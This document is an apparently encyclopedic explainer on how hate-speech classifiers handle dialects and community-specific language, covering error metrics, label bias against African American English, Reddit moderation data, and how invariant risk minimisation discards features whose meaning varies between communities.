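# Dialect and community-specific language in hate-speech detection, and what is lost when classifiers discard it

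## Hate-speech classifiers, dialects and invariance: the background

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores text as abusive or not. Social media platforms, newspapers with comment sections and academic researchers use these models to sort more text than people could read. Hate-speech detection means finding abuse that targets a group. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as language that attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of an aspect of their identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Toxicity is a broader term that also includes plain rudeness.

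Communities use different words and grammar. A phrase that signals abuse on one forum can be harmless on another, or never occur there. Anyone who builds a single classifier for several communities has to decide whether it should use these local signals or ignore them.

### How a toxicity classifier works

Almost all hate-speech classifiers learn from labelled examples. Annotators, who may be specialists or paid crowdworkers, label each post in a collection as toxic or harmless. A training program then runs the model on the posts, compares its scores with the labels, and adjusts the model to reduce the average error over the whole collection. This standard method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The training includes no definition of abuse, so any word or construction that tends to accompany the label "toxic" in the collection will raise a post's score, whatever the reason for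 the link.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day. A user submits a short text, gets back a score between 0 and 1, and treats the text as toxic if the score is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.7. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real forum, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten such comments are abusive. The score depends only on the text, not on the author, addressee or forum, so identical words get the same score everywhere.

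Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Platforms are moving to large language models that take a written moderation policy and apply it to each post. Chance and Chang (2026) examine this shift in *Policy Over Purpose*. Google's ShieldGemma outputs the probability that a post breaks the policy, while Meta's LlamaGuard 3 labels the post safe or unsafe, with a category of harm. In practice, platforms still divide posts into flagged and not flagged, so the same error counts apply.

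### Counting the errors

The table below shows invented numbers for one classifier and two groups of posts, one in mainstream American English and the other in African American English (AAE). AAE is a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans, and researchers in this field have studied it more than any other dialect.

| | Mainstream English | AAE | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
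| Posts | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Toxic and flagged (true positives) | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Toxic but missed (false negatives) | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Harmless and left alone (true negatives) | 855 | 144 | 999 |
| Precision | 64% | 31% | 54% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Share of posts flagged | 12.5% | 26% | 14.75% |

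Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low value of either pulls it down. Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the toxic and harmless classes. For the two groups together, those scores are 0.65 and 0.95, so macro F1 is 0.80.

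The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, and it is the rate that matters most to innocent users. In this example, the FPR is four times as high for AAE writers as for mainstream writers. The pooled rate of 7.5% obscures this difference because five sixths of the posts come from mainstream writers.

Two common fairness measures compare the columns. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's posts. It is not met here, since the classifier flags 12.5% of one group's posts and 26% of the other's. The measure ignores which posts are toxic, so even a perfect classifier would violate it if a larger share of one group's posts were toxic. Equalised odds requires that harmless posts be equally likely to be flagged in both groups, and toxic posts equally likely to be missed. The equalised-odds gap measures how much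 these error rates differ between groups. In the table, the miss rates are both 20%, but the false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points. Some papers report the larger of the two differences and others the sum or the average, so gaps from different papers are not always comparable.

### Words and grammar that belong to a community

AAE has grammatical rules that mainstream English lacks, including the use of "be" to mark a habit. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the dialect, part of an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, translates "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings". Sue need not be singing now. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a test of this difference that Janice Jackson ran in 1998 with children of about five and six. She showed them Elmo eating cookies and Cookie Monster ill in bed with none. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the children who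 spoke AAE pointed to Cookie Monster, and those who spoke only standard English pointed to Elmo. When she asked who *is* eating cookies, the AAE speakers chose Elmo too. (The dictionary's term "invariant be" refers to the verb's fixed form and is unrelated to the invariant features discussed below.) The construction is not hostile, but it carries information about who is probably writing, and a statistical model can pick that up.

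Hate-speech classifiers can mistake harmless talk about games for abuse. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) gathered 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels, where remarks such as "White's attack on Black is brutal" are routine. They ran two classifiers on the comments, one trained on tweets and one on posts from a white supremacist forum. They checked 1,000 flagged comments by hand and found that 82.4% were harmless, which means precision was low. But the tweet-trained classifier flagged only 1.25% of all the comments, so its false positive rate was roughly 1%. Where real abuse is rare, most of the comments a classifier flags can be harmless even if it flags very few harmless comments overall.

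Reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride, are a harder case because people also still use them as insults. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the targeted communities annotate 100 posts for each of three such slurs. Even these annotators agreed little. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Each panel had only six to nine people, drawn from networks of AI researchers, so their judgments cannot be taken to represent whole communities. But their low agreement makes it doubtful that one insider's reading can settle what a post means.

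Automated systems do no better on the same posts. Chance and Chang compared eight systems with the annotators' majority view and found agreement between −0.10 and 0.30 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa). The models are now about two years old, and current ones may do better. Part of the difficulty would remain, though, because the reading often depends on who is speaking, which the text alone may not reveal.

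### Why a classifier fails away from home

Given such differences, a classifier that does well on the data set it was trained on may do badly on another. Yin and Zubiaga review experiments that trained a model on one hate-speech data set and tested it on a different one. In several of them, macro F1 fell by about 30 points. Models built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, lost between 2 and 30 points depending on the pair of data sets. Some of the loss comes from annotators using different definitions of hate speech, and some from differences in language between platforms, which Gallacher (2021) notes in *Leveraging cross-platform data to improve automated hate speech detection*.

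The standard example of this kind of failure comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image recogniser labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its five most confident labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and not cow. Beery, Van Horn and Perona then measured the effect with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of images wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41% wrong at new locations with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered both error rates, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery was not the only cause.

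*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the cow example to explain a remedy. Suppose that most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A model can then reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. The remedy starts by separating the pictures according to where they came from. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows is strong in both places, but the variation shows that grass is part of the scenery. The shape of a cow goes with the label "cow" in every country. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) loses this information because it pools all the pictures.

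Each separate source of training data is an environment, which for text might be a forum, a platform or a dialect group. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. A model built this way should ignore the grass and so still work on a beach.

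### The 2021 conjecture

Invariance works well if everything that varies between settings is irrelevant to the label, but this is doubtful for language. The word "attack" relates to abuse differently on a chess channel than on a political forum, and knowing the local relation is useful in both places.

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, with hate speech as their example. They wrote that in ethnic community forums, some linguistic features are common to all the communities while others occur only in the comments of one. IRM would discard those found in only one community, so one would expect hate-speech detection to get worse.

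They did not measure this. They use the passage to motivate a different training method, which enforces invariance only within groups of similar environments, and their experiments use simulated numbers drawn from bell curves, with no text. Gallacher's paper, one of two they cite at this point, supports the premise that language differs between platforms, but that premise alone does not establish the conclusion. Their closing suggestion, that a model able to recognise the type of forum should judge toxicity better, is also untested.

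Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023) also used the example as motivation in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, and they stated the underlying issue more exactly. The case for IRM assumes sufficiency, meaning that the invariant features alone are enough for the best possible prediction in every environment. When a feature relates to the label differently in different communities, sufficiency fails, and a model restricted to invariant features is less accurate than it could be.

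The conjecture holds only if toxicity data contain features whose meaning differs between communities, invariance training removes those features, and removing them loses more accuracy than it gains on unfamiliar communities. All three conditions can be measured.

### Real differences of meaning and label bias

Measuring them is awkward, because a feature can predict the label "toxic" in one community and not in another for two quite different reasons.

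The same words may mean different things in different communities. In a chess comment, "black" and "attack" refer to the game. A reclaimed slur between friends is not the insult it would be from a stranger. In such cases, whether a post is hateful depends on the community, and a classifier that discards signs of that community loses relevant information.

Or the labels may be wrong. Annotators who do not know AAE may mark harmless posts in it as offensive, and a model trained on their labels will learn that habitual "be" is a warning sign. This is label bias, a systematic error in the annotations. It leaves the classifier with nothing worth preserving, since the "be" never signalled abuse in any community. (A skewed sample can do similar damage with correct labels, if whoever collected the data happened to pick up mostly abusive posts in AAE. That is the cow on the grass again.)

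The usual metrics can't be used to distinguish these situations, because they are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. If the annotators had made the same mistake as the classifier and marked the 36 wrongly flagged AAE posts in the table as toxic, the AAE column would show 52 true positives and no false positives. Precision would be 100%, the false positive rate zero and recall 93%, and the classifier would appear to treat AAE better than mainstream English. If a developer then removed the dialect signal and the classifier stopped flagging those 36 posts, measured recall would fall from 93% to 29%, even though the classifier missed no additional abusive posts. The drop would look just like the loss that Choraria and colleagues predicted.

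Invariance training may not remove label bias either. If annotators over-label AAE as hateful to the same degree in every training environment, the link between the dialect and the label is itself invariant, and IRM does not penalize a classifier for using it.

Telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the labels, such as fresh judgments by people who speak the dialect or belong to the community. The low agreement among the annotators of reclaimed slurs suggests that these judgments will sometimes conflict. Jigsaw never documented who Perspective API's annotators were, so, as Hartmann and colleagues note, outsiders can measure how often it over-flags a dialect but cannot tell whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

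## Finding which words change meaning between communities

The 2021 conjecture assumes that toxicity data contain features whose meaning differs between communities. A developer who has labelled comments from each community can look for such features in four steps:

1. Collect comments and labels separately for each community.
2. Train one model per community on that community's comments alone.
3. Run every model on the same list of words and phrases, and compare the scores.
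4. Test on new comments whether models specific to a community predict its labels better than a single model trained on everything.

The last step checks the third by testing whether knowing the community improves prediction. Separately trained models will always disagree about some phrases, if only by chance. If prediction does not improve, the disagreements are probably noise or too rare to matter.

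In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) applied all four steps to comments from 97 subreddits, the topic-based forums on the website Reddit.

### Labels from moderators' removals

Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and remove comments that break its rules or customs. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) recorded these removals between May 2016 and March 2017. They saved comments as people posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete a comment's whole reply thread along with it. That left 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits.

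Kim and colleagues left out three subreddits that no longer exist. They added comments that moderators had left up, so that removed comments made up half of each subreddit's data. Moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit.

The labels come from people who know the community, which is an advantage over crowdworkers. But moderators remove comments for many reasons besides hate, including spam, spoilers and straying off topic. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, released the data with a warning that they had no information about why moderators removed any particular comment. AutoModerator, a bot that many subreddits program with lists of banned words, made some of the removals, and the data do not separate these from human decisions. A phrase that predicts removal in only one subreddit may do so because it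 is on that subreddit's list.

### How the model scores a short phrase

An ordinary BERT classifier gives one score for a whole comment, and it is hard to tell which words produced it. Kim and colleagues trained a separate Partial Attention Transformer (PAT), a variant of this classifier, for each subreddit. During training, the program randomly splits every comment into a run of consecutive words and the rest of the comment, with a marker in the gap. From "You asked a stupid question", it might take out "stupid question" and leave "You asked a" followed by the marker.

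BERT processes each part separately and gives it two scores, one for "removed" and one for "kept". The program adds up each score across the two parts, converts the totals into a probability of removal, and adjusts the network to bring that probability closer to the moderators' decision.

Only the difference between the "removed" and "kept" numbers affects the result. If that difference is d₁ for the phrase and d₂ for the rest of the comment, the probability of removal is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(d₁ + d₂)). If d₁ is 1.5 and d₂ is −0.5, the probability is 73%. To score the phrase alone, the program leaves out d₂ and gets 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%. It can do this because the network was trained on random cuts and so learned to score fragments of all lengths.

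Because half of the training comments had been removed, a score near 0.5 means that the phrase is no evidence either way, and the scores are not removal rates on the live site. "Holy shit" scored 0.51 in the subreddit r/politics and 0.84 in r/history. A score of 0.84 means that the phrase multiplies the odds of removal by about 5. In a subreddit that removes 5% of its comments, that would raise the probability of removal from 5% to about 22%. A score of 0.51 would leave it at about 5%.

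### What the scores look like

To build the list of phrases, Kim and colleagues ran the models on 1,000 comments from each of 60 subreddits and pulled out the passages with high scores. They broke these into phrases of one to nine words and kept the 10,000 most common of each length. Every subreddit's model then scored every phrase. They published these seven to illustrate large differences:

| Phrase | r/politics | r/history | r/Games | Average over subreddits |
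|---|---|---|---|---|
| holy shit | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| fucked up | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Russian | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| do you speak english | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Trump | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Asian man | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Tesla | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

"Russian" and "do you speak english" are not abusive in themselves, but they score high in r/politics because users there were accusing one another of being Russian spies. Swearing apparently had minor consequences for commenters in r/politics and considerable ones in r/history.

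Only "Tesla" falls clearly below 0.5 in any subreddit. In r/politics, it was a mild sign that a comment would stay up. The other six phrases predict removal in some subreddits and have little predictive value in others, but none reverses to predict that a comment will stay up. Seven phrases are too few to show how common reversals are, but one might have expected more of them in a list chosen to show large differences.

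Single entries may be misleading for two reasons. The list could hold up to 90,000 phrases, so 97 models could produce almost nine million scores, and some large gaps will arise by chance. Also, the removed comments span ten months, but the comments that stayed up all come from October and November 2016, so a topic that was in the news at another time could look like a reason for removal.

Many of the strongest local signals are also unrelated to abuse. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal, probably because the subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team. In r/Games, place names such as "Utah" scored high, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement against off-topic comments. A developer who used these removals as toxicity labels would train a classifier to treat questions about a quarterback as toxic.

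An analysis of personal attacks came closest to addressing toxicity itself. The researchers grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits and picked out nine groups that could be attacks on another user. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84, and intrusive advice averaged 0.57. In a comparison of six subreddits, some were stricter than others about nearly every kind of attack. Exceptions included a subreddit with much lower scores for intrusive advice, which the researchers suppose is a forum where people come for advice. The grouping was statistically weak, but it suggests that communities differ partly in how much hostility they tolerate. A separate threshold for each community would deal with that difference, but it would not be enough for words that change meaning.

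### Does knowing the community improve prediction?

Kim and colleagues tested the models on 100 comments from each subreddit. The table gives F1 and AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen removed comment higher than a randomly chosen kept one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on the classification threshold.

| Model | What it has to go on | F1 | AUC |
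|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Training on that subreddit alone | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT | Pooled training, no subreddit names | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| PAT, three-word windows | Training on that subreddit alone | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| PAT, three-word windows | Pooled training, no subreddit names | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's written rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
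| ChatGPT | Neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

BERT gained 8 points of F1 and 10 points of AUC when each subreddit had its own model. Local word meanings may not explain all of that gain, because the pooled model was trained on comments from 60 subreddits but tested on 97, so its training data probably included nothing from more than a third of them. A cleaner comparison would train two models on all 97 subreddits, one with the subreddit names and one without.

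The PAT rows test whether short phrases alone carry the information. The program scores every three-word sequence in a comment and averages the scores. Community-specific training raised AUC from 0.74 to 0.83 but did not raise F1, possibly because the threshold was wrong for averaged scores.

ChatGPT performed much better when the prompt named the subreddit. Adding the subreddit's written rules brought no further gain on average, though it helped in five subreddits that Kim and colleagues singled out. With the rules, F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games. BERT models trained on past removals reached 0.82 and 0.85 in those two subreddits.

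Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. About 70% of violations are things like incivility, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already recognises as unwelcome. The remaining criteria often cannot be inferred from the official rules. The prompts may also have contributed, since one was about whether moderators would delete the comment and the other was about whether the rules prohibited it. Newer language models may apply written rules better, but that would not help with unwritten criteria.

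### Norms that hold everywhere, in some places, or in one

Earlier research reviewed in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how Reddit moderators work, found that subreddits have similar kinds of rules and adapt them to their own focus. Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured how far the norms behind removals overlap. They trained a simple classifier for each of 100 subreddits and ran all 100 on every removed comment to estimate which other subreddits would have removed it. The classifiers had a mean F1 of 71.4%.

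They then grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree and used a topic model to find common themes in the comments that each group would remove. Three annotators read examples and tried to name the norm behind each theme, but could not identify one for 32 of the 100 themes.

The resulting list has 8 norms that hold across almost all of the subreddits, 21 that some groups of subreddits share, and 15 that belong to single subreddits. Racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks break norms almost everywhere. Comments that only say thanks break a norm in some groups of subreddits. In r/askscience, moderators remove explanations that rest on high-school science.

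Openly racist or homophobic abuse is therefore a fairly stable signal for hate-speech detection. Less explicit hostility is not as stable, since mocking a religion or nationality, and hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, appeared as violations in only one group of subreddits (r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool).

That does not prove that the other subreddits tolerated such comments. A classifier cannot learn a norm that nobody has broken, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call a "passive norm". A subreddit where no one attacks immigrants could look just like one that permits such attacks.

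Under one nearly universal norm, moderators in most subreddits removed comments that went against the local view of Donald Trump. The topic predicts removal widely, but praise for him could get a comment removed in one subreddit and criticism of him in another.

### Evidence from outside the removal data

*Among Us* (Corso, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from community-specific classifiers, though on a different task. Its classifiers sort users rather than posts, and do not measure toxicity. They predict whether a user of one of 22 general-interest subreddits has ever commented on r/conspiracy, based on 110 averages for each user, such as how often the person swore. Separate classifiers for each subreddit had a median accuracy of 87%, compared with 76% for a single classifier trained on all the subreddits and 50% for guessing. The single classifier was between 2.5 and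 17 percentage points worse, depending on the subreddit.

Some features, such as sexual words, pointed towards conspiracy users in some subreddits and away from them in others. Frequent swearing, however, pointed towards conspiracy users wherever it was among the most useful features.

However, a pooled model can fail without any reversal. If people swear more on a joke forum than on a science forum, the same amount of swearing is ordinary on the first and unusual on the second. A model that isn't told which forum a post comes from can't adjust for this. So a gap between local and pooled models shows that communities differ, but not that any word has changed its meaning.

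*Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) gives more direct evidence about toxicity. Ten Reddit moderators tried a tool that highlights comments with high Perspective API scores, and six of them raised community-specific language as a problem. A moderator of a games forum said that phrases that seem toxic can be praise among players. A sports moderator said that emotional talk about sport led to misclassification. This evidence comes from interviews, which did not count how often the errors happen.

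The moderators found the tool's adjustable threshold useful, but it only determines how many comments the tool highlights. If a friendly remark scores higher than a real insult, any threshold that highlights the insult will also highlight the remark.

Words that are common in both a hateful community and a non-hateful one do little to help a classifier distinguish them. In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) compared forums devoted to hating a group with forums that support it or discuss its concerns. They listed the characteristic words of each side and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.28 for forums about Black people, 0.50 for those about women and 0.76 for those about plus-size people. "Weight" and "calorie" were typical both of a forum that mocked fat people and of one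 where members helped each other lose weight. If a developer compared the mocking forum only with a random sample of Reddit, "calorie" would look like a sign of hatred, an error that comparison with the weight-loss forum reveals.

### Finding local words without labels

Collecting labels for every community is expensive. Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, propose a way to find local vocabulary from unlabelled text. They took a small pretrained language model, DistilRoBERTa, and trained it further on posts from a single subreddit. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. They compared each word's vector before and after the additional training.

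The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The tenth of the vocabulary with the lowest similarity becomes the list of likely slang, names and lore. The test communities were r/Technology, r/Gaming and a subreddit for the game World of Warcraft.

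The evidence that the method works is limited. Further training made the model much better at predicting the subreddits' text. On the World of Warcraft posts, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, fell from 1,183 to 19. This shows that the model adapted to the forum, but not that it can find the forum's slang.

In a second test, the models had to fill in 90 slang words and names hidden in example sentences. The retrained models scored an F1 of at most 0.02, and the original model did as well or better. Neither test measures how many known slang words land in the lowest tenth, which matters most here.

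The method could still produce a list of words for someone who knows the forum to review. Kruk and colleagues also suggest making a hate-speech detector less confident about words whose vectors have shifted a lot. They did not test this, and it could make the detector miss hate speech, because the vectors of a hateful community's code words would shift too.

### Why connected communities keep different vocabularies

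In *Quantization Games on Social Networks and Language Evolution*, Mani, Varshney and Pentland (2020) use game theory to argue that these differences need not fade as people from different communities talk to each other. In their model, people describe quantities between 0 and 1, such as the size of a drink, with a limited number of words. Each word covers a range of sizes and stands for one value within it. People encounter some sizes in their own surroundings and hear about others from their contacts.

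Each person chooses words to minimise the average squared error, E[(X − q(X̂))²], where X is the true size, X̂ is the version that reached the person, and q(X̂) is the value of the word the person uses for it. The best value for a word is the average of the true sizes the person uses it for. Someone who mostly sees large drinks therefore needs fine distinctions among large sizes, but someone who often hears from others does better with words close to the ones those people use.

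Mani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own vocabulary. They report that several vocabularies can coexist at equilibrium, with more overlap between people who talk often and live in similar surroundings. They omit the detailed derivation of this pattern but illustrate it with five simulated people who have six words each. Contact made the five vocabularies much more similar, but not identical. One person, who heard from a single contact 5% of the time, shifted each word by less than 0.006.

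This model treats words as points on a line, so it cannot represent irony, slang or slurs, or predict which words will differ on a real forum. It does give a reason to expect closely connected forums to share more of their language, which is the intuition behind grouping similar communities instead of building a separate model for each.

### Sorting the features

A difference in scores does not tell a developer what to do with a feature. That depends on which of four situations lies behind it:

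| Kind of feature | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent elsewhere | Common in one community, rare or missing in others | "Gank", gamers' slang for ambushing another player |
| Present but uninformative | Occurs in several communities, predicts the label in only some | "Holy shit" in r/history and r/politics |
| Reversed in meaning | A sign of abuse in one community and of friendliness in another | Hostile-sounding phrases that gamers use as praise |
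| Predictive only through label bias | Predicts the recorded label, but not the judgment of informed readers | Habitual "be" in AAE |

Sorting should start with counts of how often each phrase occurs in each subreddit, because a PAT model scores any phrase, even one that never occurred in its subreddit. A few occurrences are nearly as uninformative as none. If 20 comments contain a phrase and moderators removed 12 of them, the underlying removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 removals out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%.

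If the phrase is common enough in both communities, the developer can compare how often comments containing it have the label in each, using comments that weren't used to select the phrase. The phrase is uninformative if the label is equally common with and without it. If the label is more likely with the phrase in one community and less likely with it in the other, the phrase may have opposite meanings in the two. The comments from both communities should come from the same months and cover similar topics, so that differences in news or subject don't affect the comparison.

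All of this assumes the labels are correct. To find label bias, the developer needs people who know each community to judge a fresh sample of comments, some with the phrase and some without, without seeing the original labels. If the phrase is not associated with abuse in any community in the new judgments, its predictive power came from the original labels. Phrases that score high in every community need this check just as much, because annotators may share a bias across communities.

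The word "mod", short for moderator, can be a useful feature or a bias, depending on what the classifier is for. Its score averaged 0.68 across the subreddits in the study by Kim and colleagues, and exceeded 0.9 in 12 of them. They had language models write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 classifiers predicted removal for all 50. The artificial wording may have contributed, but in 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the real comments containing "mod" had been removed. The word therefore helps a model predict what moderators will delete, but it biases a toxicity classifier trained on the same labels, because mentioning a moderator is not abuse.

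New judgments can conflict, as they did over reclaimed slurs. Specifying the author's group barely helped. Chance and colleagues found that agreement on whether to report a post was 0.18 if the author belonged to the targeted group and 0.15 if not. When judgments conflict, a developer should record how they split and leave the word unsorted, because a majority label would hide the disagreement.

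## How invariance training removes a community-specific feature

A model trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) has trouble using a word that is hostile on one forum and friendly on another, because no single weight for the word is best on both. A small example shows how IRM makes the model stop using such a word, what is lost, and when the model keeps using it.

### The IRM objective

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into two parts. The representation, Φ, turns a text into features, which are numbers that describe it. The classifier, w, turns those numbers into a score. The whole model, w∘Φ, applies Φ and then w. The risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is the model's average loss on texts from environment e, for example the average squared difference between score and label.

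ERM looks for the Φ and w with the lowest total risk. IRM adds a condition:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

provided that, in every environment e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than w.

Σₑ means a sum over the training environments. Suppose we freeze Φ and, for each forum separately, train the best classifier we can on those features. If no single classifier is best for every forum, Φ contains something whose relation to the label depends on the forum, and that Φ fails IRM's condition.

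For common losses, the best classifier depends only on the average label at each value of Φ. The condition then requires texts with the same value of Φ to have the same average label in every environment. It applies only to values of Φ that occur in more than one environment, which matters for words that one community never uses.

### IRMv1, the practical form

Checking the condition directly would require retraining the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes strict implementations as infeasible in practice. Most work therefore uses an approximation that Arjovsky and colleagues called IRMv1.

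They noticed that w and Φ partly duplicate each other. Doubling every feature and halving every weight in w leaves the scores unchanged. So they let Φ produce the score itself and replaced w with a dummy classifier, a multiplier fixed at 1. The training program then only has to check whether 1 is the best multiplier in each environment:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient ∇w taken at w = 1.

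Since w is a single number, the gradient is a slope. It measures how fast the risk in environment e would change if someone multiplied all the scores by slightly more than 1. The slope is negative when the scores are too small for that environment and positive when they are too large, and squaring it penalises both. λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, IRMv1 is the same as ERM. Choraria and colleagues (2023) set it to 100 or 1,000 so that the penalty outweighed the ordinary risk.

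### Two forums that use an expression in opposite ways

Choraria and colleagues illustrate the removal of a useful feature with an artificial regression problem. A simplified version is

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise.

Let y be the toxicity of a comment on a continuous scale. Let x₁ measure something that means the same everywhere, such as explicit threats, and let x₂ measure the use of a local expression. The coefficient of x₂, c, is +1 on Forum A, where the expression is hostile, and −1 on Forum B, where it is friendly. The two features and the noise in y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

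A model predicts a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Its average squared error on a forum is

(1 − a₁)² + (c − a₂)² + 1,

where the final 1 comes from the noise, which no model can predict from these features. Multiplying both weights by w and taking the slope at w = 1 gives 2(a₁² + a₂² − a₁ − c·a₂). The penalty is zero only if this slope is zero on both forums:

- Forum A: a₁² + a₂² − a₁ − a₂ = 0
- Forum B: a₁² + a₂² − a₁ + a₂ = 0

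Subtracting one equation from the other gives a₂ = 0, so the model cannot use the local expression. The remaining equation is a₁² = a₁, so a₁ is either 0 or 1. A model with both weights at 0 passes the test trivially, but its error is 3. The model with a₁ = 1 has an error of 2, so IRM selects it.

The table compares three models when Forum A supplies three quarters of the comments.

| Model | Weight on x₂ | Error on Forum A | Error on Forum B | Average over all comments |
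|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| IRM | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model that knows c | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ERM's weight of 0.5 is the average of c over the comments. It suits Forum A fairly well and Forum B badly. IRM raises the error on Forum A, the larger forum, by 0.75 and lowers it on Forum B by 1.25. Discarding the local feature therefore makes detection worse on average and on Forum A, as predicted, but better on Forum B.

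The size of the effect depends on each forum's share of the comments. If Forum A supplied 90% of them, ERM's error would be 1.04 there and 4.24 on Forum B. If each forum supplied half, ERM would set a₂ to 0 and match IRM.

The IRM formula counts each environment once, however many comments it has, so with only these two forums, equal counting would remove x₂ even without the penalty. The penalty's own effect appears if there are three forums like A and one like B, all the same size. ERM then still gives x₂ a weight of 0.5, while the penalty requires a weight of 0.

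Both methods do worse than a model with access to c. Such a model needs information about which kind of forum a comment comes from, which is why one might train separately on groups of similar communities. Invariance training is justified when some features do not help determine the label. In settings like this one, where every feature does, Choraria and colleagues expect ERM to beat both IRM and their own grouped method.

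### What invariance protects against

The original example has a third feature, x₃, which is an effect of toxicity and equals y plus independent noise. It could plausibly be the number of user reports, since abusive comments attract reports.

If we leave out x₂ for now, y = x₁ + noise. When all the variances are 1, the best model gives x₁ and x₃ a weight of ½ each and has an error of 0.5. A model that uses only x₁ has an error of 1, so using the reports halves the error. Suppose the developer then moves the first model to a forum where organised groups report comments they dislike, which raises the variance of the noise in x₃ to 9. The first model's error rises to 2.5, while the error of the model that uses only x₁ stays at 1.

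Arjovsky and colleagues allow x₃ to change in any way in a new environment, including being fixed at a million. Under that assumption, only a model that ignores x₃ has a bounded worst-case error.

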